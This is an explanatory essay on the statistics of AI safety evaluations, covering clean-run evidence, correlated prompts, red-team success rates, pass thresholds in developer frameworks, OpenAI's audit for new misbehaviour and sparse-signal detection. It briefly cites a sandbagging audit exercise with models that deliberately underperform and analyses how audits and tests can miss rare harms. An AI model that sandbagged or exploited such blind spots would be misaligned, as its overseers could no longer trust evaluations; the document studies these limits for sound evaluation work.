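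All of this concerns how often the model fails. A test run with no failures is almost no evidence that the model can't produce the harm at all, while one reproducible failure is nearly enough to show that it can.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

Kaur uses the formula to make a table of what a developer may claim after a result with no failures, again with the acceptable rate set at half the unacceptable one. The entries are numbers of independent runs.

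| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds that the model is unacceptable halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at this rate would come out clean less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If a model shows no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a developer worried about a failure rate of 1 in 100 can claim that the odds of that rate have fallen tenfold. The test is too small to support the same claim about a rate of 1 in 10,000, so a developer worried about that rate can claim only an upper bound of 1 in 174.

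The 5 percent row is the rule of three and does not depend on the acceptable rate. The other rows do, and they also leave out how likely an acceptable model is to produce the clean result in the first place. For an unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000 and a tenfold fall in the odds, the formulas give:

| Acceptable rate | Clean runs needed | Chance that a model at the acceptable rate comes out clean |
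|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2,302 | 100% |
| One tenth of the unacceptable rate | 2,558 | 77% |
| One fifth | 2,877 | 56% |
| One half | 4,602 | 10% |
| Nine tenths | 23,004 | about 1 in a billion |

At Kaur's ratio of one half, nine in ten acceptable models would produce at least one harmful output before the evaluation had run long enough to give the desired evidence. The table of claims is therefore useful for interpreting a result with no failures, but it is a poor guide to planning an evaluation. By the square-root formula, an evaluator needs about 31,500 runs to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate with both error rates at 5 percent, and has to accept that some of those runs will produce harmful outputs.

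### Eight test suites

Kaur compared the sizes of eight widely used test suites with these requirements. At a harmful rate of 1 in 100, seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of a misleading clean result below 5 percent. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, none of them is large enough. A model with that rate would complete AdvBench without a failure 59 percent of the time and StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73 percent of the time.

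Comparing two models is harder. If one model fails on 1 prompt in 100 and another on 1 in 200, the chance of detecting the difference ranges from 15 percent with the smallest suite to 59 percent with the largest. With AdvBench, the chance is 23 percent. Raising it to 80 percent would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

These calculations take only the number of prompts from each suite. The harmful rates are assumptions based on published estimates, which Kaur describes as sparse. The suites also measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, contributes 250 harmless prompts that test whether a model refuses too much, and the largest is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. The exact percentages therefore mean little. The broader finding, that suites of a few hundred prompts can detect harmful behaviour at rates near 1 in 100 but not near 1 in 10,000, would hold under any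 reasonable change in the assumptions. It applies only to the kinds of prompts in the suite, since a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the rate for another.

### Prior odds and the cost of each error

The required likelihood ratio, τ, need not be arbitrary. Let L be the cost of releasing an unacceptable model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one, and let O be the odds, before testing, that the model is unacceptable. Release is the cheaper choice on average if the odds after testing are at most 1/L. Those odds are O multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the evaluator should require a ratio of at most

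τ = 1 / (L · O)

Suppose the developer thinks that releasing a bad model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds that the model is bad. Then τ is 0.01. With rates of 1 and 5 in 10,000, the ratio falls to τ after about 11,500 clean runs, so the 10,000 in the example are slightly too few. Each harmful output multiplies the ratio by five, and it takes about 4,000 more clean runs to offset that. A developer who started from odds of ten to one that the model is bad would need about 17,300 clean runs.

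After a test run with no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on which failure rates seemed plausible beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The old agent caused one in about 0.15 percent of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent for the new agent, twelve times the old agent's known risk. If doctors start from the belief that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, the corresponding bound is 0.11 percent. Using a prior meant to express ignorance doesn't remove this dependence, because several are in common use and their bounds range from nearly zero to 1.8 percent.

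Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8 percent probability that she had the disorder. The probability was 5.3 percent with the average rate implied by everything the three researchers knew about the test, so the supposedly cautious bound made the illness look less likely. Similarly, an evaluator who uses the upper bound as a judge's false-flag rate will be too quick to dismiss a flagged output as a mistake.

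### Related prompts count for less

All these run counts assume that the runs are independent. If runs come in groups of k, with correlation ρ between runs in the same group, the correction given earlier divides N by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect and the quotient the effective sample size. The factor comes from the variance of a group's total. If each run has variance v, the individual runs contribute kv and the pairs add k(k − 1)ρv, so the total is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent runs.

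Adding repeats to a group eventually stops helping, because the group never gives more information than 1/ρ independent runs, however large k is. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged each item ten times. The correlations on one test set were between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgements gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), models answered 120 prompts 20 times each, and the 2,400 responses were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. Variants of a question can be nearly as repetitive as exact repeats. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation within a rule is about 0.9, so the whole benchmark has an effective sample size of about 130.

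In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) checked the correction against repeated draws of school mathematics problems. When each of 100 problems came from a different template, the standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and intervals that should have contained the true score 95 percent of the time did so about half the time.

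Safety test sets also contain near-duplicates. *FUSE* (2026) has 200 dangerous-capability queries, which the evaluators count as 162 after grouping close copies. Those copies all come from one of the test set's four sources. AdvBench is much more repetitive. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that more than 45 percent of AdvBench's 520 prompts have a near-identical partner. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11 percent of the prompts are unique, compared with nearly 94 percent of an equally large sample of mathematics problems.

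A clean result is weaker evidence when failures cluster, and how much weaker depends on how they cluster. Suppose 520 prompts fall into 52 groups of ten, with a within-group correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is 274. Putting 274 into the exact formula raises the upper bound from 0.57 to 1.1 percent. Kaur advises against this shortcut because the formula assumes a whole number of independent runs, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the harmful rate varies from group to group. For the same groups, that model gives a bound of about 0.8 percent. If the prompts in each group always failed or passed together, there would be only 52 independent trials and the bound would be 5.6 percent.

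An evaluator cannot use a clean result to choose between these figures, because ρ cannot be estimated from labels that are all the same. The estimate has to come from other data, and Qiu shows that it can come from the results of earlier systems. On a benchmark of coding tasks from 12 software repositories, the results of ten earlier submissions predicted how much clustering would widen the spread of a typical new submission's score, to within 3 percent in most designs. However, those systems solved between 10 and 90 percent of the tasks, and correlations among rare failures may be quite different.

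In the 2023 model card for Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts produced harmful responses. Kaur treats the prompts as independent and gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts that do so. The share of responses that are harmful is less certain. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24 to 1.2 percent. According to the card, about half of the responses were harmful in one of the four cases, which suggests that responses to the same prompt are highly correlated.

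Kaur looked at nine public disclosures by AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the nine disclosures gave the information about correlation needed to interpret such a result. Anthropic now publishes an approximate number of trials for at least some tests. It reports running about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and having another model check them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. If the sessions were independent, a behaviour that never appeared in them could still occur in about 7 sessions in 10,000.

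### What a red team's success rate leaves out

Red teams usually report how often their attacks succeed. To interpret that figure, an evaluator needs to know the probability q1 that the procedure elicits harm from an unacceptable model and the probability q0 that it elicits harm from an acceptable one. A successful attack multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by q1/q0, and a failed one multiplies them by (1 − q1)/(1 − q0).

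In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90 percent of unacceptable models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign reduces the odds that a model is unacceptable ninefold. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean runs to reduce the odds as much, if unacceptable models behave harmfully in 1 run per 1,000 and acceptable ones in 0.5 per 1,000. In another example, the campaign succeeds against 85 percent of acceptable models. One success then raises the odds by only 6 percent, and even five failed campaigns in a row reduce them less than eightfold. The red team would report the same 90 percent success rate against unacceptable models in both examples.

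One ordinary reason for a high q0 is repetition, because almost any model will fail at least once given enough attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison in which one attack had 392 attempts at each prompt and its rival had one. A prompt that works 1 percent of the time has about a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. They also sent harmful requests with no attack to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a very high temperature. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

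Another reason is that some prompts labelled harmful are harmless. One set that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break the developer's policy for only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities. An acceptable model might answer most of the others.

To measure q1, a red team can run its procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them. Measuring q0 also requires acceptable models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), an exercise in finding models that deliberately underperform, included three benign models with odd behaviour to test whether the auditors would wrongly flag them. Kaur considers q0 harder to estimate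 than q1 because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. Using an upper limit on q0 when no estimate is available understates the evidence from a failed campaign, which is safer than overstating it.

The number of independent trials is also easy to overstate. An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has carried out one trial. A second trial must use a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur leaves open whether adaptive attacks could find rare harms in fewer attempts than the 1/p that random testing requires. If they can, the limit of 1.4 in 100,000 for 100,000 runs would no longer hold.

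## What gap do deployment thresholds assume?

Any rule for passing or failing a model implies an acceptable and an unacceptable rate of harmful behaviour, even if its author chose neither. An evaluator can work out both from the number of runs and the maximum number of failures the rule allows, because these determine the probability of passing at every harmful rate. The graph of that probability is called the rule's operating characteristic curve. It starts at 100 percent for a model that never fails and falls as the harmful rate rises. The rule's effective acceptable rate, p0, is the rate at which a model passes 95 percent of the time, and its effective unacceptable rate, p1, is the rate at which a model passes 5 percent of the time.

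### Reading the gap off a pass rule

Suppose a developer passes any model with at most 2 harmful outputs in 1,000 runs, which looks like a limit of 2 in 1,000. The probability of passing is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 harmful outputs:

P(pass) = (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1,000 p (1 − p)⁹⁹⁹ + 499,500 p² (1 − p)⁹⁹⁸

| True harmful rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 in 1,000 | 98.6% |
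| 0.82 in 1,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 92% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 68% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 42% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 12% |
| 6.3 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 0.3% |

A model exactly at the apparent limit passes about two times in three. The rule reliably passes only models that produce at most 0.82 harmful outputs per 1,000 requests, and reliably fails only those that produce at least 6.3. Over a billion requests, those rates correspond to 820,000 and 6.3 million harmful outputs.

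When harm is rare, the curve depends on N and p only through their product, the expected number of harmful outputs, so one table covers evaluations of every size. Dividing the table's middle columns by N gives the two rates.

| Failures allowed | Expected failures at which 95% pass | Expected failures at which 5% pass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 58 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 4.7 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
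| 3 | 1.37 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 17.0 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 39.8 | 63.3 | 1.6 |

The ratio depends only on the number of failures allowed. Doubling the number of runs while still allowing two failures halves both rates, which makes the rule stricter but no better at distinguishing neighbouring rates.

A pass mark given as a percentage doesn't show the size of the gap, which also depends on the number of prompts. A mark of "at least 99 percent harmless" allows 2 failures on 200 prompts and 50 on 5,000. The gap runs from about 0.4 to 3.1 percent on the smaller test and from about 0.8 to 1.3 percent on the larger one.

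### Starting from the gap instead

Factories have long worked in the opposite direction. In acceptance sampling, which Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories from the 1920s, a buyer inspects a random sample from a lot of goods and accepts the lot if the sample contains at most c defective items. The buyer and producer first agree on four numbers. The acceptable quality level (p0) is the defect rate at which a lot should pass, and the lot tolerance (p1) is the defect rate the buyer wants to catch. The producer's risk, usually 5 percent, is the chance of rejecting a lot at the acceptable level, which is the false-alarm probability. The consumer's risk, usually 10 percent, is the chance of accepting a lot at the tolerance, which is the miss probability.

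The sample size and cut-off follow from the four numbers. For defect levels of 1 and 5 percent, the buyer can inspect 132 items and accept the lot if at most 3 are defective. This plan rejects 4.4 percent of lots with 1 percent defective and accepts 9.9 percent of lots with 5 percent defective. The developer's rates of 1 and 5 in 10,000 are each a hundred times smaller, so a plan that allows the same 3 failures needs about a hundred times as many observations, roughly 13,400 runs. The earlier figure of 18,300 runs was higher because it limited misses to 5 percent.

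After rejecting a lot, the factory can inspect every item and remove the defective ones. The developer cannot do the same, because nobody can inspect requests that a model has yet to receive.

### A target that testing cannot reach

Aviation regulators do state a rate. The usual target for a failure that could destroy an airliner is a probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one system running continuously, or 340 years for a thousand running in parallel.

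Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper on life-critical software also examined two ways around this arithmetic. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the failures that engineers find and fix during debugging, but the target lies far beyond the range of such data. The other approach has separate teams write versions of the same program and combines their outputs by voting. If two versions each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, they would fail together in only one hour in 10 billion. But experiments had shown that separate teams often make related mistakes, and checking that two versions almost never fail together takes about as much testing as checking the whole system directly.

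Littlewood and Strigini, also in 1993, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. An observer who starts with no view about a system's failure rate, and then sees the system run for t hours without failing, should give it only an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Greater confidence requires other evidence. The same holds for a language model. If every rate of harmful behaviour is equally plausible beforehand, 10,000 clean runs give an even chance that the next 10,000 will be clean, and a chance of about 1 in 100,000 that the next billion will be.

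Regulators have accepted this limit. Certification guidance for airliners requires stricter development and verification for software whose failure would do more damage, instead of requiring manufacturers to demonstrate a software failure rate.

### What the AI frameworks state

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), last updated in July, contains neither a harmful rate nor an error probability. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. The policy uses "significantly" in place of a separation gap and does not quantify it. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it.

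According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the 2023 version of the policy tied capability levels to the mitigations needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place. That version also included a numerical margin, a sixfold buffer between the models tested and the level of concern. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to show how large it should be. The buffer measured how far a model was from a dangerous capability, not the difference between two rates of harmful behaviour.

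The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But it sets no maximum acceptable probability for such harm, and requires only that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels and uses early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds that should be triggered before a model reaches one of those levels. In principle, this provides a safety margin, but the framework does not specify a general size for the margin or an acceptable chance that an evaluation will miss a model reaching a critical level.

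The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest towards requiring a margin. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must define measurable risk tiers, decide which are acceptable and include a safety margin in that decision. The Code also lists statistical significance and power among the signs of a sound evaluation. However, each company chooses its own tiers and margin, and the Code sets no minimum power.

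These documents mostly concern what a model can do, not how often it does harm. A capability threshold still needs a gap. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place danger on a single scale, on which a model has a true level y and the threshold is y*. The tests have a sensitivity r at each level, and the evaluator reports the highest level that any test detects. The probability of missing a model that has crossed the threshold is then

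P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance of a miss falls to 5 percent once the AI model is 3/k beyond the threshold. A model that has just crossed the threshold will almost always go undetected. An alert threshold should therefore be at least 3/k below the level the developer is worried about, and doubling the sensitivity halves this margin. This mathematical model is a simplification because it allows no false alarms and puts every danger on one scale. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that evaluators will usually find the detection probabilities hard to estimate.

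### Risk in words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for safety under a qualitative standard. It concludes that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about. Each of its four supporting arguments alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four arguments are at least partly independent. Butler and Finelli's objection to programs that vote applies here, because a shared flaw would weaken several arguments at once.

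Verbal ratings also make it hard to tell how much a risk has changed. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised one rating from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. A reader cannot tell from those words whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

Outside reviewers face the same difficulty. The evaluation group METR had access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

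### Harm rates in a 2026 system card

Developers do publish numbers for more ordinary harms. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 reports the share of unsafe answers on sets of difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compare these figures with the rates they later measured in real use. In each cell below, the first figure is for GPT-5.2 and the second for GPT-5.4.

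| Category | Unsafe answers on difficult prompts | Cases per 100,000 replies in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2.1%, then 5.7% | 17.8, then 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9%, then 3.4% | 7.2, then 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7%, then 0.0% | 13.2, then 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0%, then 0.0% | 0.8, then 4.6 |

A pass mark on the difficult prompts does not translate into a limit on harm in ordinary traffic, because the ratio between the two rates varies by type of harm. GPT-5.4's rate of hateful content was about 150 times higher on the difficult prompts than in real use, and its rate of sexual content involving minors was about 280 times higher. The model gave no unsafe answers to the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, yet it produced such content about 80 times in some 700,000 real conversations.

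OpenAI released GPT-5.4 although the share of unsafe answers had more than doubled for hate and nearly quadrupled for sexual content involving minors. The company evidently tolerated those increases, but a reader can't tell from the percentages how large an increase would have stopped the release. A reader would need the number of prompts in each category and the highest number of unsafe answers OpenAI would have accepted to draw the operating characteristic curve.

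### OpenAI's threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour

In one case, OpenAI did publish everything needed for the calculation. Before examining GPT-5.4's behaviour in real use, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new type of misbehaviour would occur at or above a "detectable-incidence threshold" of about 3 in 100,000. They planned to run an automated audit on a sample of real traffic to look for types of misbehaviour that OpenAI was not already tracking. The sample came to about 700,000 turns.

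They assumed that the audit would find any new type that appeared at least 10 times in the sample. The audit could then miss a type only if it appeared 9 times or fewer. They also assumed that there were at most 10 new types, and wanted at most a 5 percent chance of missing any type at or above the threshold. The chance of missing at least one type cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each, so they allowed each type a tenth of the total, or 0.5 percent. The threshold θ is the rate that satisfies

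P(X ≤ 9) = 0.005, where X is binomial with N = 700,000 and probability θ

A count of 9 or fewer has a probability of 0.5 percent when the expected count is 20.0. Dividing 20.0 by 700,000 gives 2.86 in 100,000.

The audit found no new type, as the hypothesis predicted. The result applies only to traffic like the sample, which excluded business accounts, coding sessions, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and requests from other companies' software.

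For a single type of misbehaviour, this is a rule of the familiar form "pass if at most 9 in 700,000". A type that occurs at a rate of 0.78 in 100,000 passes 95 percent of the time, and one that occurs at 2.24 in 100,000 passes 5 percent of the time. Allowing for ten types raises the upper figure to 2.86, and allowing for a hundred would raise it only to 3.4, so the threshold would change little if the assumed maximum of ten were too low. The requirement of 10 appearances matters more. If the audit could recognise a new type from a single case, the threshold for ten types would be 0.76 in 100,000.

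The assumption of perfect recall matters most. Suppose the audit detects each case independently with probability s, and must detect 10 cases to identify a type. Detected cases then occur at rate sθ, so the threshold becomes 2.86/s in 100,000.

| Share of cases the audit notices | Threshold per 100,000 turns | Turns needed to restore a threshold of 2.86 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.86 | 700,000 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 875,000 |
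| 50% | 5.7 | 1.4 million |
| 20% | 14.3 | 3.5 million |
| 10% | 28.6 | 7 million |

More data can compensate for an audit that misses some cases of every type, but not for one that cannot detect certain types at all. If each type has a 5 percent chance of being undetectable, the chance of missing it stays at 5 percent or more however common it is. With ten such types, and if detectability is independent across them, the audit would miss at least one about 40 percent of the time. No threshold can meet the allowance of 0.5 percent per type unless the audit can detect at least 99.5 percent of the types that appear often enough.

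The evidence for the audit's recall comes from one behaviour, the use of the browser tool as a calculator, which the audit would have found in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it involves a single, relatively common behaviour. One success in one attempt is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an audit that recognises only 5 percent of types.

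Even with perfect recall, 2.86 in 100,000 is the rate that the sample could reveal, and OpenAI did not declare it acceptable. A type of behaviour just below that rate would occur about 28,000 times in a billion turns. That many might be tolerable for misleading uses of the browser tool but not for help with a weapon, and the same threshold applies to both.

### Should thresholds be numerical?

Anthropic avoids fixed tests for practical reasons. Tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or indicate danger too early, and the company's most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. A threshold for risk rather than capability would require data on the harm models cause in the world. Bova and colleagues consider such thresholds hard to adopt at present because those data are lacking.

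Even a numerical threshold can leave room for dispute. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and the company revised it in both April and July 2026. Anthropic decided that a steady rate of progress should not count, even if progress would have slowed without help from AI. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

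However, Anthropic recognises that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties judge the arguments. With numbers, these third parties could work out which models a test was likely to miss, and use a table such as Kaur's to check whether a test with a clean result was large enough to support the claim based on it.

The immaturity of evaluation science is a good reason not to announce a precise probability of catastrophe, but a much weaker reason to omit the gap of an individual test. Anyone can calculate that gap from the number of runs and the cut-off, without knowing what level of risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer argues that attackers are unlikely to get round a safeguard because 2,000 independent attempts all failed. The 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is 0.15 percent per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who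 made 1,000 attempts would have a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

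## Can a few bad prompts be detected when the average looks normal?

The pass rules described so far pool all of a model's outputs into one count, which discards the record of which prompt produced which output. An evaluator may need that record if the model misbehaves on only a few prompts. Suppose 40 prompts out of 10,000 draw somewhat worse answers than they should. The overall average hardly moves, and none of the 40 stands out from the normal variation between prompts. They may still be detectable together, because slightly more prompts than expected will have fairly bad scores. Statisticians have worked out how strong this pattern must be before any test can detect it.

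### The sparse mixture model

The evaluator runs each of m prompts several times and has a judge grade every output on a continuous scale of harmfulness. For each prompt, the evaluator takes the average grade, subtracts the average that an acceptable model gets on the same prompt, and divides by the standard error of the difference. The result is a standardised score. If the tested model behaves like the acceptable one, the m scores follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (Yes-or-no labels for a rare harm don't fit this description, because most prompts would show no failures at all.)

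In a sparse mixture, a small fraction ε of the prompts have scores centred on μ instead of 0:

- ordinary model: every score comes from N(0, 1)
- sparse mixture: a score comes from N(0, 1) with probability 1 − ε, and from N(μ, 1) with probability ε

The question is how large the shift μ must be for a given ε and m. Donoho and Jin, who write n for the number of scores, put both quantities on a scale set by that number:

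ε = m^(−β) and μ = √(2r log m), with natural logarithms

The exponent β measures how rare bad prompts are. At β = 0 all m prompts are bad, at β = ½ about √m are, and at β = 1 only one is. The parameter r measures how high the bad prompts score. When m is large, the highest of m ordinary scores is near √(2 log m), so at r = 1 a typical bad prompt scores about as high as the highest-scoring ordinary one, and at r = ¼ it scores half as high.

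### The detection boundary

For β between ½ and 1, the smallest detectable strength is

r = β − ½, for β from ½ to ¾

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β from ¾ to 1

Ingster first proved this result. The curve is called the detection boundary. Above it, the sum of the likelihood ratio test's false-alarm and miss probabilities goes to zero as m grows. Below it, the sum goes to one for every test, so in the limit no test does better than guessing without the data.

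With 10,000 prompts of which 40 are bad, ε is 0.004 and β is about 0.6. The boundary is at r = 0.1, which is a shift of about 1.36 standard deviations. A test that uses only the largest score needs a shift of about 1.58. At a shift of 1.36, the 40 bad prompts add about 54 to the sum of the scores. That sum has a standard deviation of 100, so the average moves by only about half a standard error.

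The table gives the same figures for other numbers of bad prompts among 10,000, with β rounded to two decimals.

| Bad prompts | β | Smallest shift for any test | Smallest shift for the largest-score test | Movement of the average at the boundary, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.60 | 1.36 | 1.58 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 1.77 | 1.83 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 0.08 |
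| 1 | 1.00 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 0.04 |

These values apply in the limit as m goes to infinity. With 10,000 prompts, an evaluator can detect only considerably larger shifts.

If β is below ½, more than √m prompts are bad and the average is enough to detect them. The average of m scores has a standard error of 1/√m, and the bad prompts raise it by εμ, which is m^(½ − β) · μ standard errors. For a fixed shift μ, this grows without limit as m grows. With 1,000 bad prompts among 10,000, a shift of 0.4 raises the average by four standard errors.

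Cai and Wu point out that detection in this dense case depends on the direction of the shifts. If all the shifts are upward and their size shrinks as m^(−s), the evaluator can detect them when s is below ½ − β. If half of the affected prompts score higher and half lower, the average does not change. The evaluator must then look for extra variance, and s must be below (½ − β)/2. In the sparse case, mixing upward and downward shifts of equal size does not change the detection boundary.

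### Where the boundary comes from

Donoho and Jin explain the curve by counting scores beyond a cut-off. Put the cut-off at √(2q log m), where the evaluator may choose q. The normal density at a height z is proportional to e^(−z²/2), which at this cut-off equals m^(−q). Leaving out factors that change much more slowly than a power of m, the counts are:

- ordinary prompts beyond the cut-off: m^(1 − q)
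- chance variation in that number: its square root, m^((1 − q)/2)
- bad prompts beyond the cut-off: m^(1 − β) · m^(−(√q − √r)²)

The last line holds because there are m^(1 − β) bad prompts, and each must exceed its own mean by (√q − √r) · √(2 log m) to pass the cut-off. Dividing the number of bad prompts by the chance variation gives the excess in standard deviations, which is m raised to the power

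E = (1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)²

If some cut-off makes E positive, the excess grows with m and the evaluator will eventually detect it. Setting the derivative of E with respect to √q to zero gives √q = 2√r, so the best cut-off is twice the shift. At that cut-off, E equals r − (β − ½), so it is positive exactly when r is above β − ½, which is the first half of the boundary.

It may seem odd to look so far out, since the bad prompts are most common around μ itself. But a higher cut-off removes ordinary prompts much faster than bad ones. For a shift of 2, a cut-off of 2 keeps half of the bad prompts and 2.3 percent of the ordinary ones. A cut-off of 4 keeps 2.3 percent of the bad prompts and only 0.003 percent of the ordinary ones. What matters is the share of bad prompts divided by the square root of the share of ordinary ones, and this rises from 3.3 to 4.0. (It actually peaks at about 4.4,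 for a cut-off near 3.3. The rule of twice the shift leaves out slowly changing factors and becomes accurate only for larger shifts.)

If r is above ¼, twice the shift lies beyond √(2 log m), where hardly any ordinary scores remain. Going that far out would lose bad prompts and gain nothing, so the best choice is q = 1. The exponent is then (1 − β) − (1 − √r)², which is positive when r > (1 − √(1 − β))². This is the second half of the boundary, where the evidence is among the very highest scores. The largest-score test uses only those scores at every signal strength, so it is as good as any test when β is above ¾ but worse than the best test when β is below ¾.

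### Higher criticism

An evaluator who knew ε and μ could use the likelihood ratio test or pick the best cut-off directly, but evaluators usually know neither. Wrong values can make the likelihood ratio test fail. If the values are estimated from the same data, the maximised ratio grows without limit even when no prompt is bad.

Donoho and Jin's solution starts from Tukey's story of the psychologist with 11 significant results where chance would give 12.5. Tukey proposed a second-level test of the whole collection, which divides the excess by its standard deviation:

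(11 − 12.5) / √(250 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ −0.4

A value of 2 or more would have suggested that some of the effects were real. Tukey called this higher criticism, a name that Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, trace to a school of biblical scholarship. Tukey's version uses a single cut-off, 5 percent. Donoho and Jin try them all and keep the largest result. The evaluator proceeds as follows:

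1. Convert each score to a p-value, the probability that an ordinary prompt would score at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and call them t₁, t₂, and so on up to tₘ.
3. For each i from 1 to m/2, compare the number of p-values at or below tᵢ, which is i, with the number expected by chance, which is m·tᵢ.
4. Take the largest standardised excess:

HC = max (i − m·tᵢ) / √(m·tᵢ(1 − tᵢ))

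5. Conclude that some prompts are bad if HC exceeds a critical value found by simulating ordinary models.

Sorting is the slowest step, so even a million prompts are no burden for a computer.

Suppose that 40 of 10,000 prompts are bad, with a shift of 2.5. The evaluator would typically see counts like these:

| p-value at or below | Expected by chance | Observed | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
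| 0.05 | 500 | 530 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 122 | 2.2 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 21 | 3.5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 5 | 4.0 |

The model would look normal at Tukey's cut-off of 5 percent, and so would the average, which moved by one standard error. If the evaluator leaves out p-values below 1/m, the critical value for a test of this size is about 3.2 at a false-alarm probability of 5 percent. The largest excess is 4.0, which is above that value.

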